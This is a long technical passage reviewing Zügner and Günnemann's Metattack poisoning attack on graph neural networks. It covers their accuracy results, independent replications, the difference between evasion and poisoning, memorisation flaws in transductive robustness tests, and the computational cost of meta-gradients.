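Metattack doesn't change the node features, although the method allows it. Where features are binary, as in Citeseer, the attacker can score every entry of $X$ with the same formula used for edges, then make whichever edge or feature change scores highest. When Zügner and Günnemann tried this on Citeseer, with the number of changes equal to 10% of the number of edges, a GCN misclassified 37.2% of the unlabelled papers, against 38.6% when the attacker changed only edges. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two attacks may be equally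 harmful, but adding feature changes clearly didn't help. Zügner and Günnemann attribute this to counting a changed word the same as a changed edge, when a changed edge probably has more effect.

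## Metattack's accuracy results on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs

Zügner and Günnemann tested Metattack by training models on the graphs it had altered and counting the errors. They published the results at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. The models they attacked all date from 2017 or earlier.

### The 2019 experiment

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes in each graph and hid the classes of the rest. On Cora-ML that leaves 281 papers to learn from and 2,529 to predict. They made five such splits. For each split, they ran the attack with 100 surrogate training steps per flip, then trained each target model ten times on the poisoned graph, so every result is an average over 50 trainings. They computed the 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, i.e. resampling the results many times to see how much their mean varies.

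Those 50 trainings come from only five attacks, and ten models trained on the same poisoned graph will tend to be similar. Zügner and Günnemann don't say whether their resampling allowed for this. If it didn't, the intervals are too narrow. There is some sign that they are, because one of the approximate attacks has a misclassification rate of 22.5 ± 0.6% in one table and 20.7 ± 0.4% in another, at the same 5% budget on Cora-ML. A gap of a percentage point or two between attacks may therefore be noise.

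Zügner and Günnemann trained a GCN, a Column Network (CLN) and DeepWalk as targets. Like a GCN, a CLN combines each node's data with its neighbours', but it has a different architecture. DeepWalk takes random walks along the edges and learns a vector for each node from the nodes that appear near it on those walks. It uses neither features nor labels, so a logistic regression then predicts the classes from its vectors. Since the surrogate is a simplified GCN, DeepWalk is the hardest test of whether the damage transfers.

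The main baseline was DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally". For each flip, it randomly chooses either to add an edge between nodes of different classes or to remove one between nodes of the same class. DICE uses the true classes of all nodes, including the unlabelled ones, so it has more information than Metattack.

### Errors of a GCN at three budgets

The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that the GCN misclassified.

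| Graph | Edges changed | Clean graph | DICE | Meta-Train | Meta-Self | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 1% | 16.6 ± 0.3 | 16.6 ± 0.3 | 16.2 ± 0.3 | 17.0 ± 0.4 | 16.2 ± 0.3 |
| Cora-ML | 5% | 16.6 ± 0.3 | 18.0 ± 0.4 | 22.0 ± 1.2 | 24.5 ± 1.0 | 21.0 ± 0.5 |
| Cora-ML | 10% | 16.6 ± 0.3 | 19.5 ± 0.5 | 37.3 ± 1.4 | 34.5 ± 0.9 | 34.8 ± 1.5 |
| Citeseer | 1% | 28.5 ± 0.8 | 28.4 ± 0.3 | 28.3 ± 0.5 | 29.2 ± 0.5 | 30.1 ± 0.5 |
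| Citeseer | 5% | 28.5 ± 0.9 | 28.9 ± 0.3 | 30.3 ± 1.0 | 34.6 ± 0.7 | 34.2 ± 0.9 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 28.5 ± 0.8 | 29.7 ± 0.3 | 31.8 ± 1.0 | 38.6 ± 1.0 | 40.1 ± 1.2 |
| PolBlogs | 1% | 6.4 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.9 | 9.4 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 0.4 | 13.6 ± 1.1 |
| PolBlogs | 5% | 6.4 ± 0.6 | 11.2 ± 1.1 | 16.3 ± 2.9 | 22.5 ± 0.8 | 25.6 ± 1.9 |
| PolBlogs | 10% | 6.4 ± 0.5 | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 3.6 | 26.1 ± 0.6 | 28.9 ± 0.4 |

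Zügner and Günnemann summarise the result at 5% as a relative increase of "up to 48%" in the GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML. The rate rises by 7.9 points, from 16.6% to 24.5%, so accuracy falls from 83.4% to 75.5%. The relative increase depends heavily on the GCN's error rate before the attack. Citeseer's 6.1-point rise is a relative increase of only 21% because the GCN already made many errors there, while the 16.1-point rise on PolBlogs is a relative increase of about 250%.

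On Cora-ML, 399 edge flips caused about 200 additional misclassified nodes, or one for every two flips. On Citeseer, 187 flips caused about 116. On PolBlogs, 835 flips caused about 177, or one for every five. PolBlogs looks the most fragile in the table because a 5% budget allows more flips in a dense graph.

With a budget of 1% of the edges, the attack hardly affected the citation graphs. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self's 79 flips raised the GCN's error rate by 0.4 points, or about ten papers, and the intervals for the clean and poisoned graphs overlap. Under Meta-Train, the GCN was slightly more accurate than on the clean graph. Meta-Self's damage then grew faster than the budget, to 7.9 points at 5% and 17.9 at 10%. With a 25% budget, Meta-Self reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 50%. On PolBlogs, the damage grew more slowly than the budget, since the first 1% of flips added 5 points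 and doubling the budget from 5% to 10% added only 3.6.

DICE did far less harm everywhere. At 5% it raised the error by 1.4 points on Cora-ML and 0.4 on Citeseer. Even an attacker who knows every node's class therefore has to choose carefully which nodes to join, rather than joining nodes of different classes at random. Zügner and Günnemann also adapted Nettack, their earlier attack on single nodes, by picking a random unlabelled target for each flip. On Citeseer at 5% it raised the GCN's error to 31.9%, more than Meta-Train but less than Meta-Self. It was too slow to finish within three days on the other two graphs.

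### Meta-Train against Meta-Self

Zügner and Günnemann ranked the attacks in each of the nine combinations of graph and target model and averaged the ranks. With 5% of edges changed, Meta-Self had the best average rank among the attacks that a real attacker could run, 2.3 compared with 3.2 for Meta-Train, though it came first among them in only five combinations. At 10%, Meta-Train was slightly ahead, with 2.6 compared with 2.8. It clearly beat Meta-Self on Cora-ML, where the GCN misclassified 37.3% of papers under Meta-Train and 34.5% under Meta-Self. It may also have beaten Meta-Self on PolBlogs, but its interval there is wide. On Citeseer, Meta-Self stayed well ahead.

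The oracle's result is evidence against blaming bad pseudo-labels for Meta-Self's loss on Cora-ML. The oracle uses the true classes, yet it did no better than Meta-Self there at 10% and did worse at 5%, with 21.0% against 24.5%. Something else must limit both attacks, possibly the effect Peng and Xu observed, in which cross-entropy concentrates the gradient on nodes that the model already gets wrong. Meta-Train may suffer less from this because training keeps pulling the labelled nodes back towards the right answer. Nobody has tested that explanation on these results, and it would also have to account for Citeseer.

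### Transfer to other models

The next table shows what Meta-Self did to the two other targets, again as the percentage of unlabelled nodes misclassified.

| Target | Graph | Clean graph | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column Network | Cora-ML | 17.3 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| Column Network | Citeseer | 28.3 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Column Network | PolBlogs | 7.6 | 17.9 | 23.5 |
| DeepWalk | Cora-ML | 20.3 | 28.1 | 37.0 |
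| DeepWalk | Citeseer | 34.8 | 34.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepWalk | PolBlogs | 5.3 | 59.0 | 60.7 |

The damage transferred to the Column Network on every graph, but it was smaller than for the GCN. At a 10% perturbation rate on Cora-ML, the Column Network lost 5.6 points of accuracy and the GCN lost 17.9. A poisoned graph that badly damages one architecture may do much less harm to another, so an owner who knew about the attack could switch architectures.

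DeepWalk's results vary much more. On Citeseer at 5%, Meta-Self had no effect on it, but DICE raised its error to 39.1% and the adapted Nettack raised it to 41.2%. On PolBlogs its error rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, and Meta-Train at 10% raised it to 73.7%. PolBlogs has only two classes, so random guessing would be wrong about half the time, and an error of 73.7% means the classifier has learned the classes roughly the wrong way round. The false edge in the three-node example caused the same kind of reversal. The attack may have rewired the labelled blogs so that they sit among blogs of the other political side, but Zügner and Günnemann didn't investigate this.

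### Worse than ignoring the graph

The 2019 paper compares the GCN and the Column Network with a logistic regression on the words of each Citeseer paper. On the clean graph, the GCN was 71.5% accurate and the Column Network 71.7%. After Meta-Self had changed 5% of the edges, they fell to 65.4% and 67.8%. The regression was less accurate than both networks on the clean graph and more accurate than both after the attack, so its accuracy must lie between 67.8% and 71.5%.

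The citation links had therefore added less than four points of accuracy to begin with, so an attacker can make them worse than having none with a fairly modest drop in accuracy. Zügner and Günnemann published this comparison only for Citeseer. The harm is also limited, because an owner who noticed the problem could discard the links and lose less than four points. The owner of a model for PolBlogs couldn't do this, because the blogs have no features to use instead.

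### An attacker who sees 30% of the nodes

Zügner and Günnemann tested an attacker with partial knowledge on Cora-ML and Citeseer. On each graph, they started from the labelled 10% of nodes and added random neighbours until they had 30% of all nodes. They ran the attack on this subgraph, copied the edge flips into the full graph and trained the target models there.

After 10% changes, the GCN's error on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 21.2%. Meta-Self had raised it to 34.5% with access to the whole graph, so the restricted attack raised the error by about a quarter as much. On Citeseer the GCN's error rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%, although the Column Network's rose from 28.3% to 31.4%. An approximate version of the attack that needs less computation did at least as well in all four cases. Zügner and Günnemann conclude that their attacks consistently increase the error even in this setting, but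 for the exact attack on Citeseer's GCN the difference is well within the interval. They also don't specify whether 10% refers to the edges of the subgraph or of the full graph. If it refers to the subgraph, the weaker attacker made far fewer flips, and partial knowledge weakens the attack less than these numbers suggest.

The restricted attacker still knew every label and saw every labelled node, so it had access to much of the part of the graph that can change the trained weights.

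### Independent re-runs on a plain GCN

DeepRobust's developers re-ran Metattack in 2020 on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They trained a GCN on 10% of the nodes, validated on another 10%, tested on the remaining 80%, and averaged the results over five runs. Their Cora differs from Cora-ML, which the tables in the 2019 paper label "Cora". *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists the same version of Cora as DeepRobust, with 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and an average degree of 4.08. A 5% budget allows 253 edge flips on this graph.

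*β-GNN* (2025) and *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) each compare a defence with a plain GCN on Cora. The first uses Metattack with a 20% budget, and the second uses 5%. The table shows all accuracies as misclassification rates.

| Experiment | Graph | Budget | Clean (%) | Poisoned (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann | Cora-ML | 5% | 16.6 | 24.5 | 7.9 |
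| DeepRobust's developers | Cora | 5% | 16.9 | 23.3 | 6.4 |
| *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* | Cora | 5% | 18.5 | 44.7 | 26.2 |
| Zügner and Günnemann | Cora-ML | 10% | 16.6 | 34.5 | 17.9 |
| DeepRobust's developers | Cora | 10% | 16.9 | 34.4 | 17.5 |
| DeepRobust's developers | Cora | 20% | 16.9 | 51.3 | 34.4 |
| *β-GNN* | Cora | 20% | 16.4 | 41.3 | 24.9 |
| Zügner and Günnemann | Citeseer | 5% | 28.5 | 34.6 | 6.1 |
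| DeepRobust's developers | Citeseer | 5% | 25.5 | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| Zügner and Günnemann | Citeseer | 10% | 28.5 | 38.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepRobust's developers | Citeseer | 10% | 25.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 |
| Zügner and Günnemann | PolBlogs | 5% | 6.4 | 22.5 | 16.1 |
| DeepRobust's developers | PolBlogs | 5% | 4.2 | 26.1 | 21.9 |

At a 10% perturbation rate, the 2020 re-run agrees with the original to within half a point on both pairs of citation graphs. Some of that agreement is luck, since Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, but the size of the effect seems to replicate. Peng and Xu's 2026 result for Meta-Self on Cora at 5%, an error of 24.8%, is also consistent with this. The ranking at 5% replicates too. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* includes a replication on the largest components of Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer, in which Meta-Self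 did more damage than Meta-Train and was second only to the attack that the paper introduces.

The agreement is worse elsewhere. On Citeseer at 5%, DeepRobust's developers found less than a third of the original effect. On Cora at 20%, the two re-runs differ by almost ten points, though their clean accuracies are nearly the same. The 44.7% that *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* reports at 5% is an outlier, since DeepRobust's developers needed a 15% budget to do as much harm. The 2025 experiment's clean accuracy of 81.5% matches what Kipf and Welling reported with 140 labelled papers. If it used the same split, each labelled paper had more influence on the weights, which might make the attack stronger. This is a guess, and the 44.7% shouldn't count as a typical effect of a 5% attack.

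Metattack can also work on graphs with weak homophily, where linked nodes often belong to different classes. *β-GNN* tests it on two such graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel. At a 20% perturbation rate, a GCN's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 51.5% on Chameleon and from 58.4% to 42.7% on Squirrel.

Differences in splits probably explain much of the spread. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (2018) compared four kinds of graph neural network and found that changing the split could completely change their ranking. Training details also matter. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) examines how initial weights and the number of training epochs affect the accuracy of a fixed two-layer GCN architecture on attacked versions of Cora and Citeseer. Initialisation also changes accuracy on the clean graph, so in addition to accuracy under attack, the paper reports a success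 rate that takes clean accuracy into account. For the same reason, the last column of the table above is a fairer comparison than the poisoned error alone.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran over 453,000 experiments on seven attacks under one protocol. They found that the choice of target nodes and the way the attacked model was trained could completely distort an attack's apparent strength. They tested only targeted attacks, so their results don't include Metattack. Their criteria are still useful for judging the 2019 Metattack experiment, which meets one by averaging over several random splits but fails another by not first tuning the attacked model on validation data.

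### What the experiment leaves open

Zügner and Günnemann don't mention using a validation set or tuning the target models. An owner with validation labels might see poor results on the poisoned graph and choose stronger regularisation or a different architecture. The 2020 re-run had a validation set and found much the same damage on the citation graphs at 10% perturbation, so a validation set alone may not help much. A test in which the owner searches hard for settings that resist the attack would give stronger evidence.

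The target models also trained on exactly the labels that the attacker had used. If the owner held some labels back, or collected more after the attack, the model would train on labelled nodes that the attacker hadn't planned for. The attack might well be weaker then, because much of its effect depends on distorting what the model learns from labelled nodes, as a test that swapped clean and poisoned weights also suggests.

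The graphs are small, with at most 2,810 nodes in the main experiments, and the budgets are large for graphs this sparse. A paper in Cora-ML has 5.7 links on average. A 10% budget allows 798 flips with 1,596 endpoints, enough to touch more than half of the papers. Poisoning a real citation database at this rate would mean inserting or deleting hundreds of citations for every few thousand papers. A 1% budget is more plausible, but it left the citation graphs almost unharmed. Research on defences has nevertheless kept to large budgets. For example, *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its defence on versions of Citeseer and PubMed in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges.

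Passing the degree test is weak evidence that such budgets are realistic. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied four statistical tests for detecting tampering with a graph, including Zügner and Günnemann's degree test. They let an attacker on Cora generate four times as many candidate edges as needed and pick those that disturbed the test least. The tests' scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two points of its effect. With this selection, the scores stayed near zero until the attacker had changed 5% to 12% of the edges, and no test reached significance at the 0.05 level below 10%. Zügner and Günnemann's stricter cutoff relies on the same degree statistic. Jo and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network to score how likely each edge was to be an attack. It picked out the false edges better than eleven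 other methods in 23 of 28 cases, so such a detector might catch changes that the degree test would miss.

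## The weight-swap test and the memorised graph: poisoning against evasion

In the transductive setting, one edge flip can do harm both by changing the trained weights and by changing the neighbours that the model uses at prediction time. The meta-gradient adds up these two effects. Let $E(A_1,A_2)$ be the misclassification rate of a model trained on graph $A_1$ that predicts on graph $A_2$. If $A$ is the clean graph and $\hat{A}$ the attacked one, evasion raises the error from $E(A,A)$ to $E(A,\hat{A})$, and transductive poisoning raises it to $E(\hat{A},\hat{A})$.

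The same change to a graph can be evasion or poisoning, depending on whether the owner retrains the model. Suppose the owner of a database of papers retrains its topic classifier once a month, and somebody inserts false citations halfway through the month. For two weeks the old weights make predictions on the altered graph, which is evasion. Then the classifier trains on the altered graph, the false citations affect the weights as well, and the attack becomes poisoning. Some edge flips, like L–V in the three-node example, are harmless until the classifier is retrained.

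Because of this retraining, Zügner and colleagues dismissed evasion with static weights as unrealistic for transductive tasks. They added that the usual division between attacks on training data and attacks on test data fits this problem poorly. A test paper is also training data, because its words enter the averages of any labelled paper within two links.

Their case against evasion depends on the owner training a new model for each set of predictions. An owner who trains rarely and predicts often, like the one with the database, faces evasion most of the time.

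### Swapping clean and poisoned weights

Zügner and Günnemann measured how much of Metattack's damage comes from the trained weights and how much from the graph used for prediction. They trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which the attack had changed 25% of the edges, or 1,995 flips. They then ran each set on both graphs. The table gives the four accuracies.

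| | Predictions on the clean graph | Predictions on the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Weights from the poisoned graph | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these numbers and doesn't name the model or the variant of the attack. The 0.85 is a little above the 83.4% that a GCN reached on the clean graph in the main experiment.

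A model trained on the clean graph lost only 2 points of accuracy when it was run on the poisoned graph, but a model trained on the poisoned graph scored 33 points lower even on the clean graph. Zügner and Günnemann concluded that the attack works by "derailing" training and leaving the model with bad weights.

Together, the two changes lower accuracy by 45 points, ten more than the sum of their separate effects, because the poisoned graph does far more harm with poisoned weights (12 points) than with clean ones. This is probably because Metattack retrains the surrogate before each flip. From the second flip onwards, the direct term of the meta-gradient therefore measures the harm to a model whose weights are already poisoned, and a flip that harms such a model at prediction time may not harm one trained on clean data.

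An owner who discovers the attack and deletes the false edges, but keeps the trained weights, would get an accuracy of 0.52, recovering only 12 of the 45 lost points. An owner who still had the weights from before the attack could run them on the poisoned graph and get 0.83. The 0.52 also gives a rough idea of what poisoning might do in the inductive setting, where a model trains on an altered graph and is then tested on new nodes that the attacker hasn't touched. The estimate is rough because here the test nodes were in the training graph, and the attacker could choose edge flips with them in mind.

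The 0.83 doesn't show that a trained network can withstand evasion, because Metattack chose the 1,995 flips to damage a model that would train on them. An evasion attacker would choose flips that harm the clean weights, and the swap test included none of those. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against a GCN and seven defences, and found Metattack's way of choosing flips unsuited to global evasion. The strongest evasion attacks nearly always came from projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps the weights fixed, gives each possible flip a fractional value, and improves those values in small steps before settling on whole flips. The strongest poisoning attacks were those that differentiate through training.

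An experiment in *EvA* shows how much the choice of flips matters when the weights are fixed. On Cora-ML, with a 5% budget, its evolutionary search reduced accuracy to 53.0%. With the same budget but without the paper's two main improvements, the search left accuracy at 78.9%. The experiment is only loosely comparable to the swap test, because *EvA* attacked only a tenth of the nodes and set its budget at 5% of the edges that touch them. It also scored each candidate by the accuracy itself, which requires the true classes of the attacked nodes. Still, the swap test's 2 points are not a measure of how much evasion can do.

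### A model that stores the clean graph

Evasion tests in the transductive setting have a different flaw, which favours the defender. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examined adversarial training, a defence against evasion in which the network trains on altered graphs and an attacker crafts a new one at every step. Earlier studies had tested this defence transductively, so the model trained with access to the clean graph, including the test nodes and all their edges, before the attacker changed it for the test.

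A defender can pass this test without learning anything about robustness. Take any trained network $f_\theta$ and give it a memory of the training graph $G$. At prediction time the new model, $\tilde{f}_\theta$, discards whatever graph it receives and uses the stored one:

$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{G})=f_\theta(G)\quad\text{for every altered graph }\tilde{G}$$

In the notation above, the memory turns $E(A,\hat{A})$ back into $E(A,A)$ whatever the attacker does. To state this formally, let $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)$ be the number of unlabelled nodes that $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f)$ be the largest number that an attacker can make it misclassify by choosing any graph in $\Phi(G)$, the set of graphs within reach. Gosch and colleagues' Proposition 1 is

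$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(\tilde{f}_\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta)$$

The left equality holds because the two models make the same predictions on the clean graph. The right one holds because $\tilde{f}_\theta$ makes those same predictions on every graph, so every graph the attacker can choose gives the same value. $\tilde{f}_\theta$ is therefore perfectly robust and loses no accuracy.

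Proposition 2 goes further. Adversarial training tries to find the weights with the smallest $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, normally a hard problem with a maximum inside a minimum. Suppose $\theta^*$ are the weights with the fewest errors on the clean graph, and the attacker is free to leave the graph unchanged. Then for any other weights $\theta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_{\theta^*})=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*})$$

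An attacker who may leave the graph unchanged can always cause at least the clean errors, which gives the first inequality. The second follows from the definition of $\theta^*$, and the equality is Proposition 1. So no weights make the ordinary network more robust than the network with a memory, and ordinary training plus a stored graph solves the problem. This result is idealised, because nobody can find $\theta^*$ without the test labels, but Proposition 1 holds for any weights. If a stored copy of the graph is enough for a perfect score, a high score in this kind of test is weak evidence of robustness.

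Real defences don't contain an explicit memory, but Gosch and colleagues found that some had acquired one through self-training. In self-training, a first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts pseudo-labels for the rest. A second model, starting from new random weights, then trains on every node, using true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere. The unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model trains on labels that the first model predicted from the clean graph for the same nodes the attacker will target. Meta-Self also uses pseudo-labels for the test nodes, but it uses them to help the attacker.

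Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. For adversarial training, the attacker used PGD and could change 10% of the edges. Most of the improvement in accuracy under attack came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust, and adding it to self-training helped only slightly. The pattern was the same with other architectures, datasets and attack strengths. Xu and colleagues had earlier credited adversarial training with gains that came mostly from self-training.

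They then showed that a network can learn to be its own memory. A GCN always averages over neighbours in the same fixed way, so false neighbours always affect it. GPRGNN, a more flexible network, first computes a vector for each node from the node's own features and then mixes these vectors over the graph with learned coefficients:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}_n^{\,k}H\right)$$

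Here $H$ holds the nodes' own vectors, $\hat{A}_n$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and $\gamma_k$ sets the influence of information from $k$ links away. With $\gamma_0=1$ and the other coefficients at zero, the network ignores the edges. Gosch and colleagues trained it with pseudo-labels against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks, while the accuracy of a GCN trained the same way fell quickly. The network had learned to map each paper's words to the pseudo-label seen in training. It no longer needed the graph because the pseudo-labels already contained what the graph had contributed.

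The trick fails in the inductive setting, because the test nodes arrive after training and the stored graph has no row for them. A model could classify a new paper from its words alone, but it would lose the information in the citations. To use the citations, it has to take them from the graph it receives, where the attacker may have changed them. Formally, the inductive goal is a low expected error over all the graphs that might grow out of the training graph, and no single stored graph is right for all of them.

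Gosch and colleagues also point out that defending against evasion is most relevant when the data can change naturally, because malicious changes are then harder to tell from legitimate ones. They therefore repeated their experiments in an inductive setting. Adversarial training still helped if the network was flexible enough. On Cora-ML, GPRGNN trained adversarially lost about a quarter as much accuracy to an attack as GPRGNN with standard training.

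### When the stored graph is already poisoned

Memorising the graph does not protect a model against poisoning. Proposition 1 works because the model stored the graph before the attacker changed it. A poisoning attacker acts before training, so the model stores the poisoned graph $\hat{A}$ and, at prediction time, replaces the input $\hat{A}$ with an identical copy. Its error is $E(\hat{A},\hat{A})$, the same as without the memory. On the graph from the swap test, the model would have an accuracy of 0.40 with or without the memory.

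The memory could even make things worse. If somebody deleted the false edges after training, an ordinary model would recover to 0.52, but a model with a memory would put the false edges back and stay at 0.40.

Self-training doesn't help in the same way either, because the first model both trains and assigns its pseudo-labels on the poisoned graph. With an accuracy of 0.40, it would give the wrong label to 60% of the test nodes. After Meta-Self with a 5% budget on Cora-ML, about a quarter of the pseudo-labels would be wrong. The second model would then train on these wrong labels as if they were correct. It gets no clean information from the pseudo-labels, though it might still do somewhat better than the first model, since self-training can help for other reasons.

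An owner who had kept a copy of the graph from before the attack could compare the two versions edge by edge. But in the poisoning problem as Zügner and Günnemann define it, the model's owner has only the altered graph. A backup would also be incomplete if the graph were growing. An old copy of a citation database has no record of papers added since, and those papers may contain false citations.

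### Evasion edges reused as poison

Evasion becomes poisoning when the owner retrains on the altered graph, so an attacker can search for harmful edge flips against a fixed model, which is the easier problem, and then let the owner train on the result. Mujkanovic and colleagues treat this transfer as one of two general strategies for poisoning. The other is to differentiate through the training run, as Metattack does. They used only transfer for attacks on single nodes, which they say is common practice. They also used it to poison a citation graph of 169,000 papers, because unrolling the training is harder at that size.

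They compared the strategies for global attacks on Citeseer and on a graph they call Cora ML, which matches the one that DeepRobust's developers call Cora, using five random splits and budgets of up to 15% of the edges. They summarised each attack in one number, the relative area under the curve (RAUC). It comes from a plot of the model's accuracy against the attacker's budget, with a horizontal line at the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. RAUC is the area between the curve and the line, up to the budget at which they meet, scaled so that 0% is no better than ignoring the graph and 100% is perfect accuracy. A stronger attack gives a lower RAUC.

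Attacks that differentiate through training almost always did more damage than transferred ones, but the margin depended on the optimiser used in the unrolled training. When Mujkanovic and colleagues unrolled training with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, Metattack did less damage than transferred attacks, whose strength they found surprising. With plain stochastic gradient descent, Metattack did more. They also report that a method from Xu and colleagues, which alternates between changing the graph to hurt the current weights and training the weights on the current graph, is weaker than simple transfer.

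It makes sense that an attack should lose some of its effect when transferred to new weights. The attacker picks each flip for its effect on one set of weights, but training on the altered graph produces another set, which may partly adapt to the false edges. The difference between the two sets depends partly on the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the other random choices made during training. A model trained with a new seed ends up with different weights even on an unchanged graph.

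Mujkanovic and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the victim's training seed. They ran the test on a GCN and on ProGNN, a defence that learns a corrected graph together with its weights and pushes the graph towards sparse, simple structure with similar features at linked nodes. Knowing the seed made the transferred attack stronger, most clearly against a version of ProGNN they had tuned for robustness. In their first attempts on ProGNN, the flips found by PGD were effective only if the poisoned model trained with the same seed as the model under attack, because they exploited accidents of a single training run.

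To fix this, they trained several clean models with different seeds and picked one at random for each PGD step, so that the flips had to work against many sets of weights. This removed much of the dependence on the seed and made the attack stronger. Metattack has a similar safeguard, because it draws new initial weights before every flip.

The result also affects how to run these experiments. If the researcher trains the evasion model and the poisoned model with the same seed, the attacker effectively knows the seed, which a real attacker almost certainly wouldn't, and the transferred attack will look stronger than it is.

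### Which setting should a test use?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, argue that researchers should test graph neural networks with evasion attacks in the inductive setting and leave poisoning aside for now. They study attacks that add new nodes to a graph, but the argument also applies to edge flips.

It is hard to define which changes to a graph would go unnoticed. Limiting changes to the degree distribution isn't enough, because one could shuffle the features among the nodes, keep every degree the same, and end up with a graph that means something completely different. Without a good definition, an attacker can take shortcuts, such as making medical papers cite large numbers of linguistics papers, which would hardly happen in a real database. A defender facing evasion can compare incoming data with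 a clean training graph, but one facing poisoning has no such reference and can't tell how badly the graph has been altered or whether the labels still match the nodes.

Chen and colleagues show that a model can fit its labels even on a badly distorted graph, so training may give no warning of an attack. They trained a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units on Cora for 1,000 epochs, after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones. Even when every label was random, the GCN reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training nodes. A network this size has about 23,000 weights, ample to memorise the labels of the 140 training papers in Cora's usual split. They conclude that a defender who trains on a heavily poisoned graph can neither see the problem nor do anything about it, though they doubt that anyone would train on such data in practice.

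The memorisation experiment is sound, but it supports a different conclusion. If a poisoned model can appear to train normally, poisoning is harder to detect and more dangerous, which is a reason to study it. The experiment also randomised the labels, whereas Metattack leaves them correct and changes only edges. An owner who checked validation data would detect random labels at once, because a model learns nothing from them that carries over to held-out papers. The same check is less decisive against a 5% edge attack on Cora-ML, where a GCN still classifies about three quarters of the papers correctly and the owner has never seen how well it would have done on the clean graph. Comparing the GCN with a model that uses only the papers' words might reveal the attack, as it would have on Citeseer.

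The worry about a missing definition of unnoticeable changes applies to evasion too. Chen and colleagues' main finding is that node-injection attacks, which they test by evasion, exploit this gap by connecting dissimilar nodes. A defence that prunes links between dissimilar nodes stops most of these attacks. To fix this, they added a penalty to the attacker's objective. Gosch and colleagues found a related problem in evasion tests that limit only the total number of changes. The attacker could often make over 100 times as many changes as an average node has edges, enough to replace whole neighbourhoods. They added a separate limit for each node. In principle, both fixes could also be used for poisoning.

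The remaining objection to poisoning is that the defender has no clean reference. That is a real disadvantage, but it is part of the threat, because anyone who collects a graph from the web or from users may have no clean version to compare it with. Chen and colleagues call evasion the better option only until someone properly defines unnoticeable changes.

The two groups agree that evasion should be tested inductively, but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues reason that a transductive test needs the same graph for training and prediction, and an attacker who changes the graph in between breaks that condition. Gosch and colleagues object that a model can pass the transductive test by memorising the clean graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested evasion and poisoning side by side, which seems the better policy, provided that each test matches a situation that could occur. Transductive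 poisoning does, because an owner with one graph trains on it and labels the rest of its nodes. Inductive evasion also does, because a finished model may receive new nodes. Transductive evasion is hard to defend as a test, because the defender has a clean copy of every test node during training and is then tested on whether it can cope without that copy.

*EvA* uses the inductive test for this reason, and warns that transductive results carry "a false sense of robustness". It trains its models on a subgraph and adds the test nodes later. Its search skips flips between two training nodes, because a defender who remembers the training graph could reverse them, and considers only flips with at least one end among the nodes under attack. A poisoning attacker can change edges between training nodes as freely as any others.

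## Cheaper approximations of the meta-gradient and the limit on graph size

Metattack retrains its surrogate model before every edge flip and then calculates a score for every pair of nodes. This is feasible on Cora-ML, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, so a graph of a few hundred thousand nodes is too large. In their 2019 paper, Zügner and Günnemann proposed approximations that need less computation. Researchers later found a way to avoid storing the whole matrix of node pairs, but they have demonstrated it mainly for evasion attacks.

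### What the exact method costs

For a graph with $N$ nodes, $T$ training steps and $|\theta|$ weights, Zügner and Günnemann put the time for one meta-gradient at $O(TN^2)$ and the memory at $O(N^2+T|\theta|)$. Training the surrogate takes little time by comparison, since the model averages only over existing edges. The $N^2$ in the time comes from the backward pass, which adds a term for every pair of nodes at each training step, including pairs with no edge. The attacker repeats the training and the backward pass for each edge flip, so an attack with $\Delta$ flips takes time of order $\Delta TN^2$.

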